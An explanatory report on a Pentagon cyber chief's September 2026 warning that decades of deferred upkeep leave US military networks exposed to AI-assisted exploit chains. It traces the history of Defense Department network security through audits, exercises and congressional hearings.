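# The Pentagon cyber chief's September 2026 warning about AI and aging military networks

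## The Pentagon's networks and who defends them

On 10 September 2026 Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, the officer who runs and defends the US Defense Department's computer networks, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the department had put off maintaining them for three decades, to its "potential peril". *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026), published the same day, reported his reason for alarm, which was that an attacker can use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine software flaws that look insignificant one at a time. A week later a Washington Post story spread the warning worldwide, during a dispute over whether AI development should slow down.

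In September 2025, an executive order gave the Department of Defense the secondary name "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Titles and quotations from the past year therefore often use "War" where older ones use "Defense".

### The network

The Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN (DoWIN in newer official texts), is the collection of all the Pentagon's networks and systems. JFHQ-DODIN, the headquarters that directs its defense, counted more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networked and cloud environments around the world in *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024), along with 4 million computers, more than 3.2 million endpoints (devices at the edge of a network, such as laptops) and 145,000 mobile devices. These categories appear to overlap, so the counts can't be added together. Stanton has put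 the number of endpoints slightly higher, at 3.5 million, and the number of people who operate and defend the network at 250,000 to 300,000, according to *JFHQ-DODIN 10 Years On*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association.

NIPRNet, one of the shared networks, carries unclassified e-mail, web services and file transfers, and gives its users a central, protected route to the public internet. DISA's *SBU IP*, a service description archived in 2016, also lists combat support applications among its uses, so a breach of NIPRNet could hamper a military operation without exposing classified information. SIPRNet, another shared network, offers similar services for information classified as secret. It has a guarded gateway to secret-level information from allies and intelligence agencies, and organizations that connect to it must supply their own encryption devices, according to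 the companion description, *Secret IP*.

Much of what runs over the DODIN is mundane, such as payroll and the grocery stores on military bases. But JFHQ-DODIN also listed operating weapon systems, refueling aircraft and coordinating ground maneuver in wartime. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) told senators that the plans of every combatant command depend on leaders being able to send orders and share data securely. A combatant command is a joint headquarters that runs operations in one region of the world, or for one function such as transport. When troops call for fire, for example, they ask for artillery or another weapon to hit a target, and the request has to travel along a particular path of radios, links and servers before anyone can act on it. In *Statement for the Record*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Stanton (2026) explained that his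 staff map such paths so that they know which machines to protect first. In his September speech, he illustrated the same dependence with one infantryman in a firefight with a radio "on the other end of that circuit".

No single organization owns all of this. The defense headquarters has divided the DODIN into 45 areas of operation and holds one commander or director responsible for each. The owners include the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's many agencies. JFHQ-DODIN's *Understanding DoDIN Boundaries, DAOs, and Sectors* (2024) says the boundaries follow the layout of the network, not the chain of command. A four-star general's subordinate units overseas are almost always in someone else's area, and even a unit on the general's own base may be.

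Each part of the department therefore controls only some of the network it needs. A regional combatant command's own area makes up roughly a tenth of the areas its missions rely on. The rest belong to the cyber commands of the four services, eight combat support agencies and several others. A commander could keep every machine in his own area up to date and still be exposed through another area that was not, which is why JFHQ-DODIN treats a risk to one area as a risk to all.

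### Stanton's two posts

Stanton holds two jobs, a common military arrangement known as being "dual-hatted." He directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which designs, builds and operates the shared networks. He also heads the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, where he directs the defense of the whole DODIN, including the parts that DISA neither built nor runs.

DISA is the larger body. Stanton told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2025 that its workforce was roughly 20,000 (*Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network*, 2025). Slightly more than half were contractors, about 6,800 were civilian employees and about 1,200 were serving military personnel. He said the contractors do hands-on work such as running fiber-optic cable and maintaining servers. DISA's workforce is less than a tenth of the 250,000 or more people who operate and defend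 the DODIN, so most of the daily upkeep falls to people who do not work for Stanton.

Stanton's authority over those people comes from the Cyber Defense Command, which is part of US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for military operations in cyberspace. General Rudd leads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Stanton is an Army officer, but his command is not an Army organization and is separate from Army Cyber Command. The DoD Cyber Defense Command has "directive authority for cyberspace operations", which lets it issue orders across all 45 areas and check whether the owners have carried them out, according to its *About DCDC*. The command would issue an order to close a dangerous flaw, and the owner of each area would have to do the work.

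This arrangement is fairly recent. According to the DoD Cyber Defense Command's account of its own history, the early defense of military networks centered on inspections for administrative compliance, and individual organizations decided "if, how, and when" to make changes such as updating software. In November 2014 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the creation of a headquarters to unify the effort. It began work in January 2015 as Joint Force Headquarters-Department of Defense Information Network (JFHQ-DODIN), the name on the 2024 documents cited above, and reached full operating capability three years later. Stanton became its fifth commander on 4 October 2024.

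On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made JFHQ-DODIN a subordinate unified command under Cyber Command and renamed it the DoD Cyber Defense Command (Mavica 2025, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*). Congress had called for the elevation in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. A week before the change, Stanton told the senators he expected it to bring consistent training standards and readiness evaluations for all 45 owners.

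The argument for giving both jobs to one person is that a defender needs to know how a network is built, and a builder needs to know how enemies are attacking it. Stanton told the Senate in March 2026 that the arrangement leaves "no daylight between the builder, the operator, and the defender". The arrangement also meant that when he complained in September about three decades of neglected upkeep, he was partly criticizing networks that his own agency runs, although he had led it for less than two years. He was also arguing for a rebuilding program that DISA is carrying out.

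The Department of War's official biography, *Lieutenant General Paul T. Stanton*, traces a career that began in the infantry after he graduated from West Point in 1995. He led platoons in Italy and Germany and commanded a company in the Iraq war. In 2015 he transferred to the Army's cyber branch, where he commanded the brigade that protects Army networks, and he later held senior operations posts at US Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command. From June 2021 to July 2024 he ran the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence. He has three computer science degrees, including a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University, and he told the 2025 hearing that he wrote his first program in 1985, in Basic on an Apple computer. His infantry background helps to explain why he calls the network a "weapon system" and asks about its "readiness". The comparison implies that network maintenance should not be postponed, just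 as an army would not postpone maintenance on a tank it expects to use in battle.

He still held both posts in late November 2026, when *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) quoted him describing himself as "the person responsible for defending SIPRNet".

### The chief information officer

Stanton has two reporting lines. The Cyber Defense Command takes its orders from Cyber Command, while DISA works under the department's chief information officer (CIO), who was Kirsten Davies at the time of the September warning. The CIO's authority extends well beyond DISA. In June 2026, Davies ordered the combatant commands to transfer their common-use unclassified and secret networks to the agency (Bennet, 2026, *DOW CIO Kirsten Davies Mandates Combatant Command IT Asset Transition to DISA*). Unlike an order to install a particular update, such an order determines who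 will maintain a network for years.

Davies was also trying to change what the office does. In an interview, she described a growing focus on cybersecurity and the needs of fighting forces (Graham, 2026, *'Shifting gears away from being just a policy shop'*). She argued in another article, published the day of Stanton's speech, that the department had to use its skilled people far more effectively (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). Her principal deputy, the cybersecurity industry veteran Sonu Shankar, had been in the job since 24 August (Harper, 2026, *Sonu Shankar appointed as Pentagon principal deputy CIO*).

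In November 2026 Davies moved to the White House as temporary national cyber director after Sean Cairncross lost that post (Rozen, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages*). Stanton therefore provided more continuity than Davies in the months after the warning.

### Flaws, patches and old software

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability; the updates that phones install overnight often contain several patches. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers or researchers find before a fix exists.

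Large organizations usually know of more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they rank them by severity and fix the most severe first. An *exploit chain* uses several vulnerabilities in sequence to achieve what none allows alone, so rating each one separately can understate the danger. For example, one flaw might reveal an ordinary user's password, and another might let that user gain administrator powers. A team that had rated both as minor could have put off fixing them.

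*Technical debt* is the accumulated cost and risk of upgrades and repairs that an organization has put off. Delay can make the eventual repairs more expensive, as when a homeowner neglects a roof until the beams rot. The debt grows partly because programs depend on one another. An office may keep an outdated operating system because an important application will not run on anything newer, then find that the security tools it wants to buy will not run on the old system.

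The debt is hardest to reduce when the maker of a product has stopped supporting it. Ordinarily, the maker's engineers write a patch by correcting the faulty lines in the source code, the text in which programmers wrote the software, then test it and send it to customers. Customers normally have only the finished program, a long string of machine instructions that is difficult to alter safely and that the license may forbid them to alter. Once support ends, people go on finding flaws but the maker no longer sends repairs, so every new vulnerability is in effect a permanent zero-day. Patches for newer versions can add to the risk, because an attacker can study what the maker changed and look for the same mistake in the old version. The owner can pay for extended support if the maker sells it, replace the system, cut it off from other machines, or accept the risk. People who kept Windows 10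 computers faced these choices after Microsoft ended ordinary support in October 2025.

*Zero trust* is a way of limiting the damage when a flaw lets an intruder in. Older designs guard the outer boundary of a network and largely trust whatever is inside. A zero-trust design continually checks every user and device, wherever it is on the network, like an office building where staff must show a badge at every door and not only in the lobby. Stanton described the steps at the 2025 hearing. The system establishes who the user is and whether the device is secure, then uses both to decide which resources that person may reach from that machine. It repeats the check at each new request and logs everything. If the log shows something odd, the defenders can immediately revoke the user's digital certificate. Stanton said "We will never be 100 percent secure" and claimed only that an intruder with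 a foothold could no longer move about freely.

In November 2026 he gave a battlefield example, which Harper reported. An Army corps commander may decide to accept data of doubtful quality because the fight requires it. A zero-trust design lets the commander take that risk inside the corps, but anything leaving for the wider SIPRNet must first pass through a security device, so the risk stays within the corps. An unpatched machine inside the corps would still be as vulnerable as before, and the design works only if people have configured the controls correctly, which Stanton called "non-trivial".

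An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps with little human direction. Asked to arrange a holiday, an agent would compare flights, fill in the booking forms and pay, while a simple chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. An attacker can use an agent to try one way into a network after another, and a defender can use one to look for intruders or change the network's settings.

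## How upkeep was deferred from the 1990s to 2024

Stanton's three decades began in about 1996. In May 1996 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Information Security*, a study of computer break-ins at the Pentagon. According to the study, the department had 2.1 million computers and 10,000 local networks, and its offices had developed many of them with little thought for the overall system. At least 45 policy documents dealt with computer security, but none required anyone to correct a known flaw.

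The policies dated from a time when military computers stood alone. A flaw in an isolated machine endangers little else, but a flaw in a networked one can give an intruder a route to many others. Emergency response teams at DISA and in the military services regularly alerted network administrators to new flaws and suggested fixes. Some installations acted on these alerts inconsistently or not at all.

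GAO interviewed 24 people who managed or secured systems at four installations. Sixteen said they lacked the time, experience or training to do the work properly, and eight said running the system was a side duty. In an Air Force survey, 377 of 706 system administrators also said their security responsibilities were a side duty.

DISA tested a base's defenses only if the base asked, using attack techniques available on the internet. By March 1996 DISA and the services had tested less than 1 percent of the department's systems. DISA's testers got in 65 percent of the time. The agency also estimated that outsiders might have attacked the department as many as 250,000 times in the previous year. That estimate is uncertain because DISA believed defenders detected and reported only about 1 in 150 attacks.

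### Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a National Security Agency team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team only simulated its attacks on power and telephone systems in American cities, but it did break into military computers. Its priority targets included the National Military Command Center and the headquarters for forces in the Pacific. According to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing slides, the team changed and removed data, interrupted e-mail and disrupted phone service, all with commonly available hacking tools.

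Keith Abernethy, who chose the attackers' targets, said in a video about the exercise that the defenders were "on the run by the third day". *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) recounts that Abernethy also said the attackers had used only about 30 percent of what they could have. In their slides, the Joint Chiefs partly blamed poor security practices and noted that the department had no structure for coordinating its own defense.

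Eight months later, on 1 February 1998, real intruders began using a flaw in version 2.4 of the Solaris operating system to take control of the department's domain name servers, which turn computer names into network addresses. Each time, they probed a server for the flaw, used it to get in, planted a program to gather data, and came back later to collect the data. They compromised at least 11 military systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified records.

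The United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf at the time, during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Some of the traffic had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq, so investigators wondered whether Iraq was responsible. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called the intrusions, code-named Solar Sunrise, the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California. An older teenager in Israel had been guiding them.

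The intruders reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, but no classified ones. CIA director George Tenet told the Senate that the systems they reached were central to managing and deploying the armed forces. The Solaris flaw was "well-known", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff slides. During the intrusions, US Pacific Command directed its users to install the latest patches for their operating systems, a routine upkeep task.

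The two episodes led the department to set up the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense in December 1998. The Joint Chiefs had considered expanding a warfare center in San Antonio instead, but chose to put the new body alongside DISA in the Washington area, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019). Stanton's two posts continue that pairing. Martelle traces US Cyber Command back to the same task force.

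The task force could watch for attacks and direct the response, but repairing the flaws that let attackers in was a separate job. The department had announced a wider security program in January 1998 to manage such weaknesses, but GAO's *DOD Information Security* (1999) warned that the department's plans did not yet deal adequately with them.

### Alerts, inspections and unverified repairs

Also in 1998, DISA began sending out Information Assurance Vulnerability Alerts, which partly filled the gap GAO had found two years earlier. Each alert described a severe flaw and how to repair it. The services and agencies had to acknowledge the alert and then report, by a deadline, whether they had made the repair. DISA also sent bulletins about less severe flaws, which recipients did not have to follow. By early 2001, it had issued 27 alerts and about 46 bulletins and advisories.

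The department had 118 confirmed intrusions in 1999. By its own count, organizations could have prevented more than 94 percent of them by following guidance already in print, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2001). This is probably the best evidence for the early part of Stanton's complaint, because it concerns actual break-ins and comes from the department. Neglect may not have caused all of them, however. Officials said some organizations might have made the repairs and then accidentally undone them while modifying or upgrading the system.

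On 30 December 1999 the deputy secretary of defense wrote in a memorandum about the alerts that information security could "no longer be relegated to a secondary concern", according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit Report on Information Assurance Challenges* (2000). A year later only the Navy and the Marine Corps were giving DISA the required reports on their repairs, so the department could not tell which critical systems were still open to known methods of attack.

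DISA did better in the large data centers it ran itself. It wrote detailed standards for setting up the software there and sent inspectors to check. By the end of November 1998, the inspectors had found 14,860 weaknesses in 542 reviews, and the centers had reported correcting 11,418 of them. GAO tested 55 weaknesses that DISA's database listed as fixed and found that about a quarter were not. The inspectors often did not verify a repair until their next regular visit, 15 to 36 months later.

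The Pentagon did make repairs during the "three decades" of deferred upkeep. Even if a quarter of the reported repairs had been false, DISA would still have made more than 8,000. But among the organizations GAO examined in 1999, only DISA had a comprehensive way to find, track and fix its weaknesses. Elsewhere, improvements depended on individual commands.

### Weapon systems

For years the department concentrated on protecting its networks and ordinary office systems, such as accounting, and gave much less thought to the computers inside weapons. Many program offices tried to avoid security tests because they had no security requirements to meet. The emphasis changed around 2014, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). By then the department probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity.

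Many weapons connect to the DODIN, so deferred network upkeep can affect them too. An intruder who gets into a poorly protected business system may be able to move to a weapon, or interfere with something the weapon depends on, such as navigation. Even a new, well-designed system takes on some of this risk if it has to exchange data with an old one.

GAO reviewed the department's security tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major programs tested had flaws that could endanger their missions. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

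One test team found that the program office had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, which they attributed to contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

GAO chose these cases as illustrations, which is partly why they are striking. It withheld the names of the weapons, cautioned that the examples did not apply to every system, and noted that programs may correct a flaw before a weapon enters service. The finding about nearly all major programs is much stronger evidence of a general problem. Most assessments also lasted only a few days to a few weeks, a limit that an enemy would not face.

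The department had issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents on the subject since 2014, and had begun to run more of the longer tests that find more flaws. GAO's 2018 study also described exploit chains, which it called "vulnerability chaining". In 2018, finding such chains still took a good deal of skilled human labor, but the Pentagon's auditors already knew of the danger that Stanton described in 2026.

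### How a delay becomes permanent

Suppose a supply depot orders spare parts through a program written for one version of an operating system, and the operating system's maker will stop supporting that version in two years. The depot's commander can pay for an upgrade now or leave it for later.

Money to upgrade the depot's network would have to come from a budget that also covers fuel, training and building repairs, and people quickly notice when those are cut. At higher levels, network upkeep competes with ships and aircraft, which have delivery dates and give commanders new capabilities, whereas a successful upgrade would leave the depot ordering spare parts just as it did before. In 1996, GAO found that top managers in many defense organizations did not consider computer security a priority, so training and protective technology took "a back seat" when they divided up the money.

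The department had also set no common priorities or funding requirements, and each service decided for itself how much to spend. In fiscal 2000 the Air Force expected to spend more than $43 million on its information warfare center and emergency response team, and the Navy less than $4 million on the equivalent work, according to GAO's 2001 study. Senator Mike Rounds has since called IT a "bill payer", meaning a budget that officials cut to cover costs elsewhere.

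If the commander waits, the depot saves the full price of the upgrade this year but accepts a higher chance of a break-in. That risk appears in no budget, and the staff may not notice a break-in when it happens. In one weapon test that GAO reviewed, testers imitated an attack by rebooting the system, and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed without explanation. In another, testers worked for several weeks before anyone detected them. A commander who has postponed an upgrade and seen no harm has little reason to decide differently next year.

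Upgrades can also break things. A depot cannot stop shipping parts while technicians find out why new software has garbled an order. A faulty patch that would inconvenience the users of an e-mail system could be catastrophic in an aircraft. One program office was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons could receive updates only when they returned to particular locations. A few systems were so fragile that parts of them shut down when testers merely scanned them. GAO accepted that there were valid reasons to delay or forgo some patches, though this meant weapons might operate for long periods with known flaws.

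The ordering program also keeps the depot on the old operating system. GAO found a similar case in the 1990s at a site whose mainframe ran an operating system the vendor no longer supported. Managers said they needed it for application programs that nobody had upgraded to run on a current version. The site also ran undocumented programs, which makes an upgrade harder because technicians cannot be sure what the old software does.

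The last obstacle is permission, since an authorizing official has to decide that a military system's cyber risk is acceptable before the system goes into operation. Since 2014 the department has made these decisions under its Risk Management Framework, which replaced an earlier certification procedure. Routine patches do not normally reopen the decision, but a new operating system can. The depot may then have to document its security controls again, have them tested and wait for a signature. The old system keeps its existing approval until that comes up for renewal, so keeping it can be easier than upgrading, even though it is riskier.

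The department still has good reason to control changes. On one system that GAO examined in 1999, 74 user accounts could alter the program code without a supervisor's approval, although management thought only four people should have that power. Without checks, people could introduce new flaws as easily as they fix old ones.

After waiting several years, the depot has to replace the operating system, rewrite the ordering program, retrain its staff and obtain a new authorization, all at about the same time. The commander could perhaps have paid for one of these jobs with money left over at the end of a good year. All four together now need their own place in the department's budget, where they compete with weapons for funding.

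### The Joint Regional Security Stacks

In the 2010s the department spent heavily on security equipment for its networks. Each base, post and camp had its own, of differing types and ages. The Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS) were meant to replace this equipment with standard sets at regional sites. Each stack filled many racks and combined firewalls, which block unwanted traffic, with tools for detecting intruders. The plan was to reduce thousands of local stacks worldwide to about 25, according to DefenseScoop's *The rush is on to sunset JRSS, a controversial Pentagon IT program*.

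By late 2018, 14 of a planned 23 stacks were in place on NIPRNET, the unclassified network. DISA was also working to increase the capacity of the long-distance network that would carry traffic to them.

In a March 2018 test, an Air Force squadron that specializes in playing the enemy attacked a network behind the stacks, and the operators did not detect it. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of military equipment, concluded that the stacks were "unable to help network defenders protect the network" against realistic attacks. It saw little improvement since a test the previous July.

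The equipment came from 37 manufacturers, and operators lacked the training to make it all work together. DISA's operations center needed 17 more government staff, and the Army could not certify that it had enough people for its share of the work. DOT&E also said that each stack might carry too much data for anyone to manage securely. It advised the department to stop installing stacks until they were shown to work.

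The 2018 test covered only the Air Force's version, so the problems might have been limited to that service. A test in July 2019 also included the Army and the Navy, and the preliminary results were again poor. The testers rechecked 17 known problems, could close only 8, and found 5 new ones.

Part of the explanation is that the department classified the stacks as a "technology refresh", a term for the routine replacement of old equipment. It therefore did not provide the staff and training that normally come with a major program, DOT&E found in 2019. The classification also exempted the stacks from the department's main acquisition rules, although their estimated cost was over $520 million, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation of the Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019). Nextgov's *Audit Raises Concerns for Pentagon's Joint Regional Security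 Stacks* (2019), a news report on the audit, gave the cost as $2.2 billion.

The audit did find that the stacks reduced the number of routes by which an enemy could attack the network. This helped because defenders have to watch and maintain every connection. But the department had bought the machines without arranging for enough trained people to run them, which deferred part of the cost.

The stacks did not have to pass any test before users were moved onto them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) cited the program as an example of installing technology to meet a schedule, and warned that adding security afterward gives enemies time to gain footholds that are hard to find and remove. DOT&E recorded that the moves continued in 2020 against its advice, although in August officials postponed work on stacks for the secret network, SIPRNET, until fiscal 2023.

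In July 2021, under that year's defense authorization law, the department's chief information officer decided not to install the stacks on SIPRNET and to retire those on NIPRNET within five years, according to DOT&E's *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)*. The department would move to zero trust instead. In January 2022, DISA awarded a contract for a prototype called Thunderdome, which DISA deputy director Chris Barnhurst described as a change from defending the network to protecting the data (DISA). The agency planned to start moving users to it in late fiscal 2023 and was also looking at how to combine it with SIPRNET's modernization. The services could adopt Thunderdome or build their own zero-trust systems, DOT&E reported.

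## What audits and hearings found in 2025 and early 2026

After abandoning the regional security stacks, the department gave all its organizations until 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to meet their targets for the zero-trust designs that would replace the stacks. In June 2025 GAO reported on the progress of 24 of the Pentagon's major business programs. News reports highlighted that two programs had no approved cybersecurity strategy and four had no plan for zero trust. Both numbers are correct, but they cover a small part of the Pentagon's computing and come mostly from what the program offices told GAO.

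### GAO's review of 24 business programs

GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) was the sixth in a yearly series that Congress requires. It covers business systems, which handle matters such as pay, health care, contracting, accounting and supplies. One holds the records of who is eligible for military benefits. GAO included every program that the department listed in July 2024 as a major business investment on the Federal IT Dashboard, a public government website. It left out seven programs that the department added by October, after the review had begun.

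GAO tested its questionnaire on one program, sent it to all 24 offices in September 2024 and followed up until March 2025. It checked some answers against documents and interviews but did not validate them all. GAO's 2018 study of weapons had drawn on tests in which people tried to break into the systems, but no one did such testing for this review.

The department planned to spend $10.9 billion on the 24 programs from fiscal 2023 through fiscal 2025, with 43 percent going to the four largest. Twelve programs reported cost increases since January 2023, ranging from $6.1 million to $815.5 million, with a median of $173.5 million. Seven reported delays of three months to four years. Officials blamed new requirements, higher contractor prices and the difficulty of moving systems to the cloud, among other things.

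Delays like these affect upkeep because an old system usually has to stay in service until its replacement is ready. The Air Force began investing in a combined personnel and pay system in 2009, and in February 2025 the program still reported no software releases.

On security, the offices gave these answers:

| What the program offices reported | Programs, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some form of cybersecurity assessment | 23 |
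| An approved cybersecurity strategy | 22 |
| Security testing during development | 20 |
| Operational security testing | 19 |
| Zero trust in use to some extent | 14 |
| Zero trust planned but not in use | 6 |
| No plan for zero trust | 4 |

A cybersecurity strategy sets out a program's security requirements and the information its testers will need. GAO checked whether each program had an approved strategy but did not judge the contents, so some of the 22 strategies could be poor. But the number of programs without one has fallen, from ten in GAO's 2022 review to six in 2023 and 2024 and two in 2025. Of those two, one expected to have a strategy by December 2025 and the other had no date.

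In the body of its review, GAO reported that 14 of the 24 programs had started implementing zero trust, "to varying extents", and that six only had plans to. Its summary overstates this result by listing all 20 as implementing zero trust. The other four had no plans, but this may be slightly less serious than it appears, because department officials said one of them was relying on a larger organization's strategy. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, attributed the missing strategies and plans to the four largest programs, but GAO's counts refer to all 24.

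GAO made one new recommendation, which concerned performance reporting rather than security. It asked the secretary of defense to make sure that programs already in operation publish at least five measures of their performance, such as customer satisfaction, as required. Five of the 19 operational programs had not done so. GAO also repeated five earlier recommendations that the department had not carried out, including one that every program should have a cybersecurity strategy. It said it would keep monitoring progress on zero trust.

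The department agreed with the new recommendation and said it had introduced checks on the data in April 2024. GAO looked again in May 2025 and still found gaps. In August 2026 GAO listed the recommendation as open. By then the White House budget office had announced that it was closing the dashboard, and GAO was asking what agencies would have to report instead. The closure could make later reviews harder, since GAO had used the dashboard to choose which programs to review and to find out what they cost.

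According to a footnote in GAO's July 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, the next IT review would come out later that year. On 29 September, GAO's *Fraud Risks in Defense IT Systems Are Costing Taxpayers Billions* announced a report on 18 business systems with planned costs of $10.3 billion for fiscal 2024 through 2026. This may be that review, although the announcement does not say so. The report focuses on fraud, which can weaken security when a contractor charges for protections but leaves them out. The department had not assessed fraud risk for 5 of the 18 systems and did not know whether it had for another 3. GAO also noted that the Pentagon had been trying to modernize its IT for more than three decades, about as long as the neglect Stanton described.

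### What 24 programs can show about the whole network

The 24 programs were all the major business programs on the list at the time, so GAO's counts describe that group fully if the offices answered correctly. The programs were not a random sample, so the counts cannot support an estimate for the rest of the DODIN. For example, 4 of the 24 programs had no plan for zero trust, but this does not mean that a sixth of the Pentagon's networks have none, because a program may run across many networks and share each of them with many other programs.

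The group also accounts for only roughly 6 percent of the department's IT and cyber spending. Its planned cost averaged about $3.6 billion a year, while the department requested $64.1 billion for IT and cyber activities in fiscal 2025. That request excludes some software that the department pays for through weapons programs. The review did not cover weapons, classified systems, or the cables and routers that DISA runs.

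Other systems could be in better or worse condition. Major programs have their own offices and budgets, and GAO questions them every year. A small application on one base gets much less attention, so its owner may well have put off more maintenance. But an application without its own zero-trust plan may run on a network whose operator has already installed the controls.

It is also hard to judge Stanton's warning from the review, because he was complaining about upkeep and GAO's security findings are about testing, strategies and zero trust. Whether a program has an approved strategy doesn't show how many patches it is missing. The best evidence for his complaint would be the number of machines running software that the maker no longer supports, or the number of known unpatched flaws and how long they have been there.

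The review gives some support to the explanation of how delay becomes permanent. Problems with money and permission, which held back the hypothetical supply depot, were also holding back some of the Pentagon's largest business programs. The most common key challenge was budget constraints, which 14 of the 24 offices named. Nine named cybersecurity requirements that kept changing, and program officials said that having to obtain two types of authorization caused delays and duplicated work.

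A break-in at one of these systems could do harm even if it never reached a weapon. GAO warned that it could expose sensitive information about service members and their families.

### The May 2025 hearing

Three weeks before GAO published its review, Stanton appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Its chairman, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, praised the work on zero trust but called the schedules for new defenses "too slow". According to the hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025), the Pentagon's zero-trust office had announced two later deadlines that April. It expected full zero trust in 2030 for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power supplies, and in 2035 for weapon systems. The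 2027 deadline therefore left out some of the hardest equipment to patch.

Rounds asked what would protect these systems in the meantime. Stanton described Thunderdome, DISA's zero-trust system, and said where the agency had installed it. He did not name any interim measure for weapons.

Jacky Rosen of Nevada, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about the administration's cuts to the civilian workforce. Stanton said DISA would lose about 10 percent of its people, a figure that, given Rosen's question, probably refers to civil servants and not contractors. He called this a chance to "ruthlessly realign" the agency and said he was asking the department to let him rehire for particular jobs. DISA was losing staff while taking over networks that other defense agencies had run for themselves.

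When Rosen asked whether he had the resources to continue building zero trust, Stanton listed the projects under way and said "We are not waiting," without answering yes or no. Rounds later asked whether Congress had given him enough money and authority to keep his best people, and Stanton said he believed it had. Both questions gave him a chance to complain of decades of underfunding, but he did not.

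Rounds also asked how the department measures the readiness of its networks. Stanton said his headquarters sends teams to the 45 areas of operation to assess the organizations that provide cybersecurity there, then records the results in the system the military uses to report the readiness of its forces. These assessments cover far more of the DODIN than GAO's questionnaire did, but they rate the organizations defending the networks, and a very capable organization may still have to protect old equipment. Stanton said of the measurements, "We can do better," and gave no scores.

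### The March 2026 hearing

The senators spoke much more bluntly about old equipment when Stanton returned on 24 March 2026, this time with Kirsten Davies, the new chief information officer. In his opening remarks, Rounds called defense IT budgets the "bill payer" for other priorities. He said this had created a technical debt problem "of historic proportions" in both hardware and software, which adversaries were already exploiting, and that the department had to patch what it had while it built something better. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026) records no figures or examples from him to support this. Still, Rounds, the senator who oversees Stanton's work, had put the main points of Stanton's September complaint on the public record almost six months earlier.

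In her opening remarks, Rosen listed the "backlog of technical debt" among several long-term problems she did not want the department to forget. She told Stanton he could speak to its practical effect on modernization, but she did not go on to ask a question about the backlog. She also complained that the department had been slow to give Congress information, which had created a "trust deficit".

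Rosen used the phrase "technical debt" twice in the open session, and Rounds and Davies used it once each. Stanton did not use it. The session lasted only 46 minutes, and some of that went to a dispute over the department's use of models from the AI company Anthropic.

Rounds came closest to the subject when he asked how far modernization had progressed and whether troops could be confident of operating if an enemy attacked their networks. Stanton talked about undersea cables, fiber-optic lines and satellites, and said that forces always have another route if one fails. Having other routes helps when a cable is cut, but not much against an intruder who uses a flaw in old software, because the same software may be running at the end of every route.

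Davies was more critical. When Rosen asked about the authority to operate, the approval a system needs under the Risk Management Framework, Davies said the framework was hard to understand "because it's broken, it's fragmented, and it's static".

Davies called the framework "static" because it captures a system's risk at one moment. If officials approve a payroll program in January and someone finds a serious flaw in it in March, the January documents will still describe the program as an acceptable risk. She wanted the department to check systems continually, with automatic scans of their code and a shared store of up-to-date results.

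The fragmentation makes people repeat work. If the Navy has already tested a piece of software, the Army should be able to reuse the results. The department calls this inheritance, and Davies said people were finding it very difficult. An office that wants to replace an old program with one already in use elsewhere may therefore have to pay to repeat another office's tests. Davies said the department's chief information security officer, appointed a few weeks earlier, would take charge of the reform.

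Rosen warned that if bad code gets through a fast approval process, it may spread across the system before anyone catches it. Davies agreed.

In her written statement, *Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations of Department of War Networks*, Davies (2026) also criticized her own office. She wrote that it was "currently focused on cybersecurity compliance as an output", when compliance should follow from a well-run program. Early inspections of the military's networks had the same weakness. Davies had only recently taken the post, so she was mostly criticizing arrangements she had inherited. She was also arguing for more central control of IT under the chief information officer, and describing the system as fragmented helped her case.

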